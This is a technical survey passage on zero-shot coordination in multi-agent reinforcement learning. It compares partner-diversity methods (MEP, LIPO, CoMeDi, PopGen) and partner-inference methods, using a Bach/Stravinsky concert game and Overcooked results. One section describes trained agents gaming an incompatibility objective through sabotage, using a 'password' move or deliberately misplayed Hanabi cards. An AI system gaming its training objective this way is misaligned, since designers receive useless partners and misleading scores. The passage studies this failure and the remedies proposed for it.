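Here $J$ with a single policy is a self-play score, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on diversity. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the partners' trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, differ. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) explains it as a balance between covering many trajectories across the population and keeping each partner predictable. For two partners in the one-shot concert game, the divergence is 0 if both always pick Bach and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2\approx0.69$, if one always picks Bach and the other always picks Stravinsky.

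Maximum-entropy population-based training, or MEP, compares single actions instead of whole trajectories. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, add a bonus for the entropy of the population's average policy $\bar\pi$. This entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(\pi_i)+\mathrm{JSD}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n).$$

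The bonus therefore rewards randomness within each partner as well as differences between partners. In the concert game, two partners that each choose by tossing a coin earn the same bonus, $\ln 2$, as a pair in which one always picks Bach and the other always picks Stravinsky. The committed partners do better only on the game's own reward, because a coin-tosser playing with a copy of itself matches only half the time.

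MEP also changes the second stage so that the new agent trains more often with partners it does badly with. It ranks the partners from 1 for the easiest to $K$ for the hardest, and in the simplest setting it selects each partner with probability proportional to its rank. With one Bach picker and one Stravinsky picker, the harder partner appears in two-thirds of episodes.

This would keep a Bach fan without memory from settling on one choice. While it picks Bach, the Stravinsky picker is the harder partner, so Bach pickers make up only a third of its encounters. That is less than 2/5, so it does better by switching to Stravinsky. The Bach picker then becomes the harder partner, and the agent has a reason to switch back. The best average such an agent can guarantee itself with every partner is 1.2, by picking Bach 2/5 of the time.

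MEP did well in more complex games, where agents could observe their partners. Zhao and colleagues found that, when paired with a model of a human player in five Overcooked kitchens, it outscored both TrajeDi and FCP, using half as many partners as FCP. It also learned faster than TrajeDi in a one-step matrix game from the TrajeDi paper. With real people, MEP agents did about as well as two people playing together. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents carried soup in only one direction, whereas the MEP agent went either way depending on where the person stood, which looked very much like following a partner's convention.

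Both kinds of bonus can reward differences that don't matter to a partner. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two pairs of cooks that divide the work the same way but take different routes around the kitchen. Their trajectories differ, but a cook from one pair could work well with a cook from the other. In Melting Pot's version of the concert game, one agent might collect Bach items from the north of the map and another from the south, so a population could look diverse by this measure even if none of its agents picks Stravinsky.

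### Rewarding incompatibility

Cross-play scores are a more relevant measure of how much partners differ. *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2023) introduced LIPO, which trains partners to score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other.

Suppose one pair has settled on Bach, and a new pair maximises its self-play score minus $\alpha$ times its cross-play score with the Bach pair. The new pair would score $2.5-2.5\alpha$ by settling on Bach and 2.5 by settling on Stravinsky. Any positive $\alpha$ favours Stravinsky, while an ordinary run would settle on it only half the time. Charakorn and colleagues found that LIPO consistently discovered more solutions than other methods in several games with more than one goal. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, agents that trained with LIPO partners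 were more robust.

However, agents can get a low cross-play score through sabotage. In a repeated concert game, the new pair could pick Stravinsky in the first round as a password and Bach in every later round. If a member of this pair meets an agent from the Bach pair, it sees Bach in the first round, recognizes a stranger and picks Stravinsky from then on. The two agents earn nothing together, but each pair still picks Bach in nearly every round when its own members play each other, so the population has gained a useless partner instead of a second convention.

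Sarkar and colleagues report that this happens in practice. Hanabi agents trained to be incompatible deliberately played cards that didn't fit, which ended the game quickly. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a remedy called ADVERSITY, which reinterprets an agent's observations using hypothetical hidden cards that would make them plausible in self-play. The agent then can't tell whether it is playing with a stranger, so it can't safely sabotage the game. Sarkar and colleagues describe the method as very effective in Hanabi, but it needs hidden information to reinterpret, and a repeated concert game has none if both players see every past choice.

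CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' own method, doesn't need hidden information. It trains partners one at a time, and each new partner $\pi_n$ maximises

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the existing partner that it plays best with. The last term is the score from "mixed-play". In these episodes, the opening moves are a random mixture of self-play and cross-play, and then the game switches to self-play without warning. Only rewards after the switch count. An agent that responds to a wrong password with sabotage now risks hurting its own score.

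The weight $\beta$ needs some care. Sarkar and colleagues tested it in a game where two players on a line of five positions try to land on the same one. Without mixed-play, a player stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, ending the game with a large penalty. With $\beta=0.5$ this never happened, and the new pair played perfectly together. With $\beta=1$ the new agent followed exactly the same path as the existing convention in 24% of games, so some diversity was lost.

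They also trained an agent to imitate all the conventions that CoMeDi found and to play well with itself. In a study with 25 people in one Overcooked kitchen, this agent averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.48 for a version without mixed-play and 2.08 for self-play. People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner.

Even without sabotage, rewarding incompatibility can leave conventions out. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) analyses a game in which two players try to meet at one of four corners, which differ in value. LIPO's objective gives a score of $36-48\alpha$ to a population that covers all four corners and $40-40\alpha$ to one that covers only two corners, each twice, so the second population scores higher for every positive $\alpha$. This happens because agents that head for different corners can still earn something, so the four conventions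 aren't fully incompatible. The problem doesn't arise in the concert game with no reward for a mismatch.

### Comparisons from 2026

Two papers from 2026 compared several of these methods, but neither included TrajeDi or ADVERSITY. The first two columns below come from Teiletche and colleagues' landmark game, where the maximum score is 2. The other columns come from Sriraman and colleagues, who tested agents with partners that each followed one fixed convention. These scores run from 0 to 100, and every convention in these versions of the games had the same payoff.

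| Method | Four landmarks, average | Four landmarks, worst partner | Matching one of eight actions | Six landmarks | Shared manufacturing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 0.93 | 0.00 | 95 | 89 | 90 |
| MEP | 1.45 | 0.62 | 69 | 52 | 79 |
| LIPO | not tested | not tested | 96 | 91 | 74 |
| CoMeDi | 1.56 | 1.40 | 68 | 66 | 63 |

FCP did worst in one study and was at or near the top in the other. The number of partners probably explains much of this. Teiletche and colleagues used four runs with three checkpoints each, and four random runs cover all four landmarks only 9% of the time. Sriraman and colleagues gave FCP 30 or 40 partners, depending on the game, and gave the other three methods between 5 and 20. If 30 partners came from 30 independent runs, they would miss at least one of six equally likely landmarks only about 2.5% of the time. When ordinary runs reach every convention fairly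 often, using many of them can work as well as a diversity bonus. The bonus matters more when there are few partners or when some conventions are rare.

The second stage also affected the results. CoMeDi normally trains its final agent partly by imitation. When Sriraman and colleagues replaced this with a best response with memory, CoMeDi's score rose from 66 to 80 with six landmarks but fell from 63 to 38 in the manufacturing task. So a poor result for CoMeDi as a whole doesn't necessarily mean its partners lacked variety.

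Teiletche and colleagues' own method, PopGen, does not train partners. A language model lists different ways to play the game and then writes a program for each one. Agents that trained with four of these programs had the highest average score in all four games, including 121 in Overcooked against 86 for CoMeDi. In the landmark game the advantage was small (1.70 against 1.56), and results varied a lot between runs. The test partners were also short hand-written programs, and they did not test the agents with people. Like Melting Pot's bots, these partners may leave out conventions that are hard to describe in words.

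### When later partners differ from the training population

A Bach fan without memory that trains with an evenly split population learns to pick Bach. If 80% of the partners it later meets pick Stravinsky, it averages 0.6, while always picking Stravinsky would earn 1.6. An agent with memory that has learned to respond to both conventions loses much less, because a wrong first guess affects only one round.

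An agent may have no useful response to a convention that never appeared in training. In Teiletche and colleagues' Overcooked tests, partners from self-play mostly fetched onions and put them in the pot. The FCP agent that trained with them never learned to load onions itself, and scored zero with partners that only served soup. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports a similar failure with human players. A model trained on the play of an existing population generated new training partners, which generally improved results with people. But one CoMeDi population had no strategies involving tomatoes, so the model didn't learn any, and the resulting agents did poorly with people.

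Designers rarely know which mixture of partner strategies to train against. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) treats the distribution of human strategies as unknown. In Sarkar and colleagues' study, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the convention that ordinary self-play found, three mostly followed another and two a third. No one followed a single convention perfectly. Giving equal weight to all eight conventions in that study's population would have overstated the rare ones. However, Sriraman and colleagues found that equal weights helped when the test partners were themselves spread evenly across conventions.

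### When partners want different outcomes

FCP, MEP, LIPO and CoMeDi were all designed for games with a shared reward, where a policy plays well with itself if the pair earns a high reward. When the players' payoffs differ, the designer must choose a welfare function to score each pair, and that choice can determine which conventions enter the population.

In the lopsided concert game, for example, the payoffs are (4,1) for Bach and (2,2) for Stravinsky. If the designer scores pairs by their average payoff, which ranks outcomes the same way as the sum, and the population already contains a Bach pair, a new pair trained to be incompatible with it scores $2.5-2.5\alpha$ at Bach and 2 at Stravinsky. It therefore chooses Stravinsky only if the weight $\alpha$ is above 0.2. Teiletche and colleagues used 0.25 for CoMeDi, which would be just enough. If the designer instead scores pairs by the worse-off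 player's payoff, the population starts with a Stravinsky pair. A new pair then scores $2-2\alpha$ at Stravinsky and 1 at Bach, so a weight of 0.25 would produce a second Stravinsky pair.

Conflicting preferences also change what the final agent learns from partners that give way. Suppose every partner in the population repeats the agent's last choice. With a shared reward, the agent gains nothing by leading them to one concert instead of the other. With separate rewards, a Bach fan earns almost 3 per round by always picking Bach, and a Stravinsky fan earns as much by always picking Stravinsky. If these two agents were then paired, each would keep picking its favourite and both would score nothing.

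There is less direct evidence from games with conflicting interests. Strouse and colleagues mention earlier work in which training with partners who had varied preferences made agents more cooperative, but that result does not show which of several cooperative outcomes agents choose. The Melting Pot comparison of RPM, a method that resembles FCP, did not cover that choice either.

Köster and colleagues' berry experiment with a changing majority is closer to the problem, since varied partners with conflicting tastes did not teach the agents to adapt. But all the networks in that experiment were learning at the same time, unlike the partners in the two-stage recipe. An agent that adapts in a two-player concert game with fixed partners also earns more as soon as it matches its partner, without waiting for a whole group to change.

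## Working out which convention a partner follows

An agent trained with varied partners still has to find out which kind of partner it has now. This is easiest when the partner's habits never change, because everything the agent learns about the partner stays true for the rest of the game.

Suppose a Bach fan plays ten rounds of the concert game with a partner that always picks the same concert. Half of the possible partners always pick Bach and half always pick Stravinsky, and each player sees the other's choice after every round. The table gives the Bach fan's total payoff.

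| Bach fan's strategy | Partner always picks Bach | Partner always picks Stravinsky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks Bach | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Opens with Bach, then follows the partner | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Opens with Stravinsky, then follows the partner | 27 | 20 | 23.5 |
| Knows the partner's type in advance | 30 | 20 | 25 |

Opening with Bach and then following the partner averages $2.5T-1$ points over $T$ rounds, only one point less than knowing the partner's type in advance, however long the game is. Always picking Bach averages $1.5T$. In a single round both strategies average 1.5, because the partner has made no earlier choice to follow.

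The Bach fan sees its partner's choice whichever option it opens with, so its opening doesn't affect what it learns. It should therefore choose its opening by the same 2/5 threshold as in a single round.

A partner-conditioned policy chooses actions based on what the agent has observed of its current partner, such as past choices or, in a game with a map, the partner's movements and the items it picks up. In a simple version, the agent uses these observations to estimate what the partner will do next, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that estimate.

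### Updating a belief

One observation is enough if partners never make a stray choice. Suppose instead that a "Bach type" picks Bach 90% of the time and a "Stravinsky type" picks it 10% of the time. Let $\beta$ be the probability that the partner is a Bach type. After the partner picks Stravinsky, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

$$\beta'=\frac{0.1\beta}{0.1\beta+0.9(1-\beta)}.$$

If the Bach fan starts with $\beta=0.5$, seeing the partner pick Stravinsky once lowers it to 0.1. The chance that the partner picks Bach next is then $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1=0.18$. The Bach fan expects a payoff of 0.54 from Bach and 1.64 from Stravinsky, so it switches to Stravinsky.

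With a starting belief of 0.9, the same observation lowers $\beta$ only to 0.5. The chance of Bach in the next round is also 0.5, which is above 2/5, so the Bach fan should pick Bach again and switch only after a second Stravinsky pick. If it started out believing that one partner in a thousand was a Stravinsky type, it would need to see four Stravinsky picks in a row before switching. If it gave Stravinsky types no chance at all, no number of observations would change its belief. An agent that has trained only with a Bach picker behaves much like an agent with that fixed belief.

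### Networks that learn to infer

Most trained agents do not calculate these probabilities explicitly. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM, has memory and can learn to track its partner instead. The mix of partners it trains with takes the place of the starting belief.

This can work very well in a simple game. Sriraman and colleagues tested recurrent agents in the 20-round matching game with eight equally good actions. The agents could see their partner's last three actions, and most matched a fixed partner within one to three rounds. Even a perfect agent has to guess in the first round, with a one-in-eight chance of being right, so the best possible average is $(1/8+19)/20=95.6\%$ of the maximum. Agents trained with FCP or LIPO partners nearly reached that limit.

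In a version of the game where ordinary training found some conventions far more often than others, Sriraman and colleagues raised scores by up to 40% by giving every convention equal weight in training. (Their own method, ConventionPlay, also trains with partners that can switch conventions. Its agents therefore hold out for three to six rounds before giving way, which costs them up to about 5% with partners that never switch.)

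More recent work uses transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which can process a long record of past play at once. The network's weights stay fixed during the game, but its behaviour changes as the record changes, which researchers call adapting in context.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, trained such a network on games between partners with hidden preferences and agents that had learned the best response to each partner. In training, the network receives a record of play with one partner and an unrelated situation from the game, and must predict what that partner's best-response agent would do there. Because the situation doesn't continue the record, the network has to infer how the partner behaves rather than extend a sequence. At test time the record starts empty and grows with each episode. In Overcooked and a football simulation, CooT outscored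 agents trained with diverse populations, agents that kept learning during the test and earlier methods for fast adaptation.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for two similar methods, one of which CooT builds on. The agents played a harder version of Overcooked with partners that kept the same policy, yet they often scored below simple random baselines and hardly improved from one episode to the next. Giving the agents longer records or showing them the partner's actions did not solve the problem.

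The choice of test partners probably explains part of the difference. CooT's test partners came from the same pool of trained agents as its training partners, whereas Jing and colleagues trained with partners produced by reinforcement learning and tested with hand-written ones. In their kitchens, each cook also saw only part of the room and the recipe changed after each delivery, so an agent could fail for reasons other than misreading its partner.

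Adaptation in context also works when the players' interests conflict, at least in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents with partners defined by five random numbers, which gave the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents had no label identifying their partner, yet they settled on the best response to it within a 100-round game. Five such probabilities could also describe a partner that always picks Bach or one that alternates between concerts, so similar training might work in the concert game. However, another learner can exploit an agent that reliably adapts, so this training would not be a complete solution.

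### Choosing from a set of responses

In *PADiff*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that training to maximise a single expected return often leaves an agent with one dominant way of acting. They use a diffusion model, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, to keep several ways of cooperating available. Other researchers train separate responses and a mechanism for choosing among them.

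OPRE, one of the algorithms in Melting Pot's baseline tests, works this way. Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *OPtions as REsponses*, gave it 16 options, each a different way of acting, such as gathering a particular item. During training, the algorithm can use what the other player saw, much as an athlete can watch a replay after a match. It learns which option suits each hidden situation, and also learns to estimate the right option from the agent's own history. Only that estimate is available in play, where the agent's policy is

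$$\mu(a\mid h)=\sum_z p(z\mid h)\,\eta(a\mid h,z).$$

Here $h$ is the agent's history, $p(z\mid h)$ is the weight it puts on option $z$, and $\eta$ gives the probability of action $a$ under that option. In Melting Pot's concert game, an agent that saw its partner picking up Stravinsky items could move weight from an option that gathers Bach items to one that gathers Stravinsky items. If it misread the partner, training could correct the weights without changing how well it gathers either kind of item.

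Vezhnevets and colleagues tested OPRE in a version of rock-paper-scissors where players gather items on a map before a confrontation. After training by self-play, the agents met unfamiliar opponents that each specialised in one item. Ordinary recurrent agents did barely better than chance. OPRE won most of the confrontations that it could win when trained directly against those opponents, but by smaller margins. In one episode it crossed the map, saw the area with the rocks, abruptly changed its option weights and went to collect paper. A recurrent agent that was also trained to predict its opponent's items did not show the same benefit.

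These results may not carry over to the concert game. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to another, so self-play keeps producing opponents with different strategies. In the concert game, self-play stops producing this variety once a pair settles on one concert, so OPRE would probably still need a varied set of training partners.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes a method called TBS that starts from such a set. It groups the partners by how well they play together, using the similarity score

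$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}.$$

In the one-shot concert game, two pairs have a similarity of 1 if they go to the same concert and 0 if they go to different ones, so the groups would match the conventions exactly. TBS then trains one response for each group.

TBS uses recurrent networks that predict the partner's next goal, such as picking up an onion. One network is trained on all the partners, and each of the others is trained on a single group. At every step, TBS plays the response for the group whose network's predictions have so far been closest to the general network's. It has no evidence at the start, so it opens with a random response. In the ten-round concert game, a random opening followed by perfect recognition would average 23.75, only a quarter of a point less than opening with Bach.

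TBS did at least as well as a single best response in six of seven Overcooked kitchens when the cooks could see the whole room, and in all seven when they couldn't. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew as the training population increased from 5 to 75 partners. Another method, which updates Bayesian beliefs during the episode, chose the same action as the partner's original teammate at least as often as TBS did but had a lower average score. Agreeing with the original teammate more often therefore does not always improve cooperation.

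Explicitly modelling partners does not guarantee success either. In Wang and colleagues' Melting Pot comparison of MRDG with other methods, two others that infer a partner's type or behaviour scored only 0.18 in Pure Coordination, far below RPM, which simply trains with stored policies.

### Separating skill from convention

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built agents that learn a task separately from each partner's conventions, so that they do not have to relearn the task with a new partner. A task module learns what is worth doing with partners in general, and another module for each partner learns that partner's conventions. The agent multiplies the action probabilities from the task module and the current partner's module, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

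Suppose the concertgoers can also go to a third hall that is always closed. The task module might give Bach, Stravinsky and the closed hall probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. If the partner module for someone who picks Stravinsky gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the combined probabilities are about 0.11, 0.88 and 0.005. The task module makes the closed hall very unlikely, and the preference for Stravinsky over Bach comes from the partner module.

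During training, a penalty pushes the task module towards the average of the best responses to all the partners. When a new partner arrives, the agent keeps the task module, adds a new partner module and continues training both. Shih and colleagues found that this sped up adaptation in a matching game, a block-placing task and a small version of Hanabi. This is not zero-shot coordination, because the agent needs further training with each new partner, and the players in these tests shared the same rewards.

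An experiment with 23 pairs of people tested whether a convention carries over to a new task. The pairs played a matching game and then a changed version of it. On their first try at the changed version, they matched more often when they had already played with the same set of good options than when the set was new, even though both cases had two equally good options. A person's past choices can therefore be useful evidence in a new situation if the options are similar.

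### Watching a group before joining it

Sometimes an agent can learn the local convention before its first encounter. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, add a few observations of the group to ordinary self-play. Each simulated player $i$ maximises

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is its expected score with the other players' policies $\pi_{-i}$, and $D_i$ contains observed situations and the actions that real members of the group took in them. The second term rewards the player for making those actions likely, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

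In the concert game, this shifts the line between the two outcomes. Suppose the data contain one Stravinsky pick for each role. Adding the extra term to the earlier equation for the sum of the log-odds gives

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=5(p+q-1)-\lambda(p+q).$$

A pair that starts on the old dividing line, where $p+q=1$ and $S=0$, now settles on Stravinsky, as do some pairs that would otherwise have settled on Bach. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a related result for games in which conforming becomes more attractive to one player as the other conforms more closely. They show that if learning starts from the observed actions, every starting point that already led to the observed convention still does, and others can start to.

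They tested the method in three games:

- **Traffic.** Over 20 training runs, groups of ten drivers learned to keep either left or right. Twenty observations, two per driver, were enough to steer a new agent to the right convention, but far too few to learn to drive by imitation alone.
- **Language.** A speaker used 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, so there were at least $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ incompatible codes. Imitation was enough for the speaker, but listeners needed self-play as well.
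- **Stag Hunt.** Ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, the new method often did.

The Stag Hunt result is encouraging for the lopsided concert game, where ordinary training may almost never settle on Stravinsky. The method can also help in one-shot encounters, because the evidence comes from the group rather than the current partner. But it depends on the group already having a stable convention, and a few observations of one group don't help with a stranger from another. Lerer and Peysakhovich left games with partly conflicting interests for future work.

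### Where inference fails

A perfectly predictable partner can mislead an agent that considers too few possibilities. Suppose the Bayesian Bach fan described above, which considers only two types of partner, meets one that alternates between the concerts. If the partner starts with Stravinsky, the Bach fan's belief falls to 0.1 after each Stravinsky pick and returns to 0.5 after each Bach pick. The Bach fan therefore always picks the concert its partner doesn't, and earns nothing in ten rounds. If it ignored the evidence and always picked Bach, it would earn 15.

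Adding "alternates" as a third type, with all three equally likely at the start and the same 10% rate of stray choices, raises the Bach fan's total with an alternating partner to 23 out of a possible 25, whichever concert the partner starts with. But the Bach fan does worse with a partner that always picks Stravinsky. After one Stravinsky pick, it now estimates a 0.42 chance that the partner picks Bach next, just above the 2/5 threshold, so it tries Bach again. It earns 16 with this partner instead of 18, which lowers its average with the two fixed types from 24 to 23.

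TBS did better in Overcooked when it used more of the episode to identify its partner. This is expected because each test partner kept a single policy, but old evidence could mislead an agent if its partner changed policy halfway through.

The agent must also record the information that the partner's choice depends on. If a partner goes to Bach from the north of the map and to Stravinsky from the south, a list of its past choices alone may look random. A recurrent network that sees the partner's position could learn the rule, but only if training included partners whose choices depended on position.

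A player can correctly infer its partner's convention but do so too late to get the full benefit. In Melting Pot's version of the concert game, suppose a Bach fan gathers five Bach items before discovering that its partner has gathered five Stravinsky items. If it fires the beam at once, it earns 0.61. If it first gathers five Stravinsky items, half of its inventory is still Bach and it earns 1.07. If it had watched its partner before gathering anything, it could have earned 1.53 with the same five Stravinsky items. To earn 1.53 after the mistake, it would need to gather 35 Stravinsky items.

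## When both partners adapt, and when one refuses

Copying the partner's last choice works well when the partner never switches, but two players who both do it can keep miscoordinating forever. If a Bach fan and a Stravinsky fan each start with their own favourite and then copy the other's last choice, they go to different concerts in the first round, swap in the second and swap back in the third. Over ten rounds both earn nothing, whereas each would have earned at least 18 with a partner that never switched.

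### Switching at random

An agent can break this loop by sometimes repeating its last action instead of switching. Suppose each agent switches with probability $s$ after a mismatch, and both stay after a match. After a mismatch, they match in the next round if exactly one of them switches, which has probability $2s(1-s)$. This probability is zero if they always switch and highest at $s=1/2$, where they match half the time and need two more rounds on average to do so. Over ten rounds, agents that switch at this rate and open with a mismatch earn about 20 points each instead of nothing.

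Only one of the two agents has to randomise. If it switches with probability 1/2, the pair has a 1/2 chance of matching in the next round, whatever the other agent does. This rule therefore works both with a partner that always copies and with one that never switches. However, joining a partner that never switches takes two rounds on average, while an agent that always follows would do it in one.

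Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied this problem for players with identical preferences, who use a past match as a precedent for later rounds. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, describe the rule for two options, in which each player picks at random until they match, and then both either repeat that choice or alternate between the two. Coordinating is easier with three equally good options, because if the players miss in the first round, exactly one option remains that neither has tried, and both can choose it in the second. With two options, a mismatch uses up both, so the players can only randomise again.

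Goyal and Janssen object that choosing between repeating and alternating is another coordination problem. After the players match at Bach, one may expect both to repeat it while the other expects both to switch to Stravinsky. No finite run of matches settles this permanently. Two agents from one developer would probably share a rule for what to do after a match, but strangers might not.

They make a related point about beliefs that also applies to the concert game. Suppose the Bach fan always picks Bach, but the Stravinsky fan is sure that the Bach fan will eventually give way, with probability 1/2 in each round. The Stravinsky fan then expects Bach with probability 1/2, which is below its threshold of 3/5, so it picks Stravinsky. After the mismatch, its estimate for the next round is the same. Bayes' rule never corrects this, because the Stravinsky fan assigned zero probability to a partner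 that never gives way. If the Bach fan holds the mirror-image belief, both insist forever, each still giving the other a 1/2 chance of yielding in the next round.

People do not reliably find the best rule either. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning only when the experimenters limited both the players' information and the mental effort the task required. Some players failed to use the optimal strategy even when there was only one.

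### Holding out for the favourite

Fair coin tosses suit players who don't mind where they meet. But each fan prefers a different concert, so if the concert where they first meet decides every later round, each has a reason to keep choosing their own.

Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, works this out for a game of two rounds. With the concert payoffs, if players who match in the first round return to the same concert in the second, a match is worth 6 to the player whose favourite it is and 4 to the other. If players who mismatch fall back on the mixed equilibrium, worth 1.2 to each, then in equilibrium each player picks its favourite 63% of the time in the first round. They match in that round 46.5% of the time, slightly less than in a single-round game. If players who match instead agree to visit the other concert in the second round, either match is worth 5 to each player, and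 they pick their favourites half the time and match half the time. A conflict of interest therefore answers Goyal and Janssen's objection in one respect, since it gives the players a reason to prefer alternating.

The damage from holding out grows with the length of the game. Suppose the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, so that it lasts 100 rounds on average, and the players repeat their first match until it ends. In the symmetric equilibrium, each player insists on its favourite 98% of the time, and they need about 26 rounds to find their first match. Each expects about 200 points, no more than it would get by giving way in the first round to a partner that always insists. Two players who chose by tossing fair coins would expect about 248 each. But this is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise its total to about 297 by always picking its favourite. If the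 players instead take turns after their first match, the insistence rate is only 52.5%, according to a formula in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005).

People often miscoordinate in single-round games, where they cannot take turns. *Normative conflict and history dependence* cites earlier experiments in which up to 60% of games ended in a mismatch, compared with 52% in the mixed equilibrium of the concert game.

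### Resampling before punishing

The norm-adaptive policy of Stastny and colleagues switches randomly between fairness rules (welfare functions) instead of concerts. The original amTFT follows one welfare function and punishes a partner that gains by departing from it. amTFT($\mathcal{W}$) starts with one welfare function from a set $\mathcal{W}$ and draws again from the set if the partner appears to be following a different one. It checks for defection and punishes it only if it finds no such disagreement. An agent can therefore avoid mistaking an egalitarian partner for a defector.

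In the lopsided concert game, with (4,1) for Bach and (2,2) for Stravinsky, an agent that maximizes the sum of payoffs goes to Bach and one that follows the inequity-averse rule goes to Stravinsky. Suppose two agents each hold both rules and choose between them with equal probability. After a mismatch, each switches rules with probability 1/2, as in the coin toss above, so they agree after two more rounds on average. If one agent holds only one rule, the other still takes two rounds on average to match it. If each holds only one rule and the rules differ, they never coordinate. In their experiments with this game, Stastny and colleagues likewise found that coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common.

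The results for the bargaining Coin Game are less clear-cut. The rows below show the set held by the agent in one seat, and the columns show the other agent's set. A score of 1 is the best possible outcome under at least one of the two rules.

| | Sum | Inequity-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

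Agents with no rule in common fail in only one of the two seatings. In that seating, giving the row agent both rules raises the score from 0.12 to 0.91, while giving the column agent both raises it only to 0.69. The second score is below the 0.82 that two agents reach when both follow the sum, so the flexible column agent apparently does not always settle on its partner's rule, or takes a while to do so.

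The method also requires each agent to know its partner's rewards, during and after training, and the designer to list the welfare functions in advance. An agent may still mistake a partner for a cheat if the partner follows a fair rule that isn't on the list.

### The price of flexibility

These scores measure whether the agents cooperate, not who benefits. The next table gives the long-run payoffs in the lopsided concert game, excluding the first few rounds, when flexible agents search for a common rule. The Bach fan's payoff comes first.

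| Bach fan's rules | Partner follows the sum | Partner is inequity-averse | Partner holds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Stastny and colleagues describe adding rules to an agent's set as a weak Pareto improvement, meaning that neither player loses and at least one may gain. This holds here when the partner has a single rule. A Bach fan that follows the sum and adds the inequity-averse rule gains 2 with an inequity-averse partner and loses nothing with one that follows the sum. With a flexible partner, however, its payoff falls from 4 to 3, because that partner would have gone to Bach without the added rule.

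An agent can try to limit this loss by drawing its preferred rule more often. If a Bach fan draws the sum 90% of the time and its partner draws evenly, they end up at Bach in 90% of games and the fan averages 3.8. But the fan then needs ten draws on average to join a strictly inequity-averse partner. If the two agents prefer different rules and each draws its own 90% of the time, they agree on only 18% of draws.

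No cleverer policy escapes this trade-off entirely. Stastny and colleagues consider two pairs of policies, $\pi^w$ and $\pi^{w'}$, each in equilibrium and each optimal for its own welfare function. When a member of one pair meets a member of the other, player $i$ earns at most

$$\min\{V_i(\pi^w),\,V_i(\pi^{w'})\}.$$

The reason is the same as for strangers from separate training runs that have each reached an equilibrium. In the lopsided concert game the limits are 2 for the Bach fan and 1 for the Stravinsky fan. Each real match gives one player more than its limit and the other exactly its limit. An agent that reliably reaches a match with followers of either rule must therefore be exploitable, meaning that some partner could gain by changing its own behaviour. For instance, a Stravinsky fan that has been accepting 1 at Bach can insist on Stravinsky, wait for the flexible Bach fan to give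 way and earn 2. Stastny and colleagues point out that this holds even when the agents can communicate.

The flexible agent cannot protect itself by yielding only to sincere egalitarians, because a Stravinsky fan that always picks Stravinsky out of fairness makes the same choices as one that picks it only out of preference.

### Stubborn or adaptive?

A designer who expects strangers to adapt has a reason to build an agent that doesn't. In the symmetric concert game, let a stubborn agent always pick its own favourite, and let an adaptive agent join any partner that won't move. Two adaptive agents settle on either concert with equal probability. Ignoring the first few rounds, an agent's average payoff per round is:

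| | Partner is stubborn | Partner is adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn agent** | 0 | 3 |
| **Adaptive agent** | 2 | 2.5 |

A stubborn agent earns half a point more than an adaptive one if all its possible partners adapt, and 2 points less if they are all stubborn. Let $x$ be the share of stubborn agents among possible partners. A stubborn agent averages $3(1-x)$ and an adaptive one averages $2x+2.5(1-x)$. These are equal when $x=1/5$, so in the symmetric equilibrium 20% of agents are stubborn. Two stubborn agents meet in 4% of pairings, and only those pairings fail. Both types average 2.4 points, twice as much as in the mixed equilibrium of a single round and slightly less than the 2.5 they would get if nobody were stubborn.

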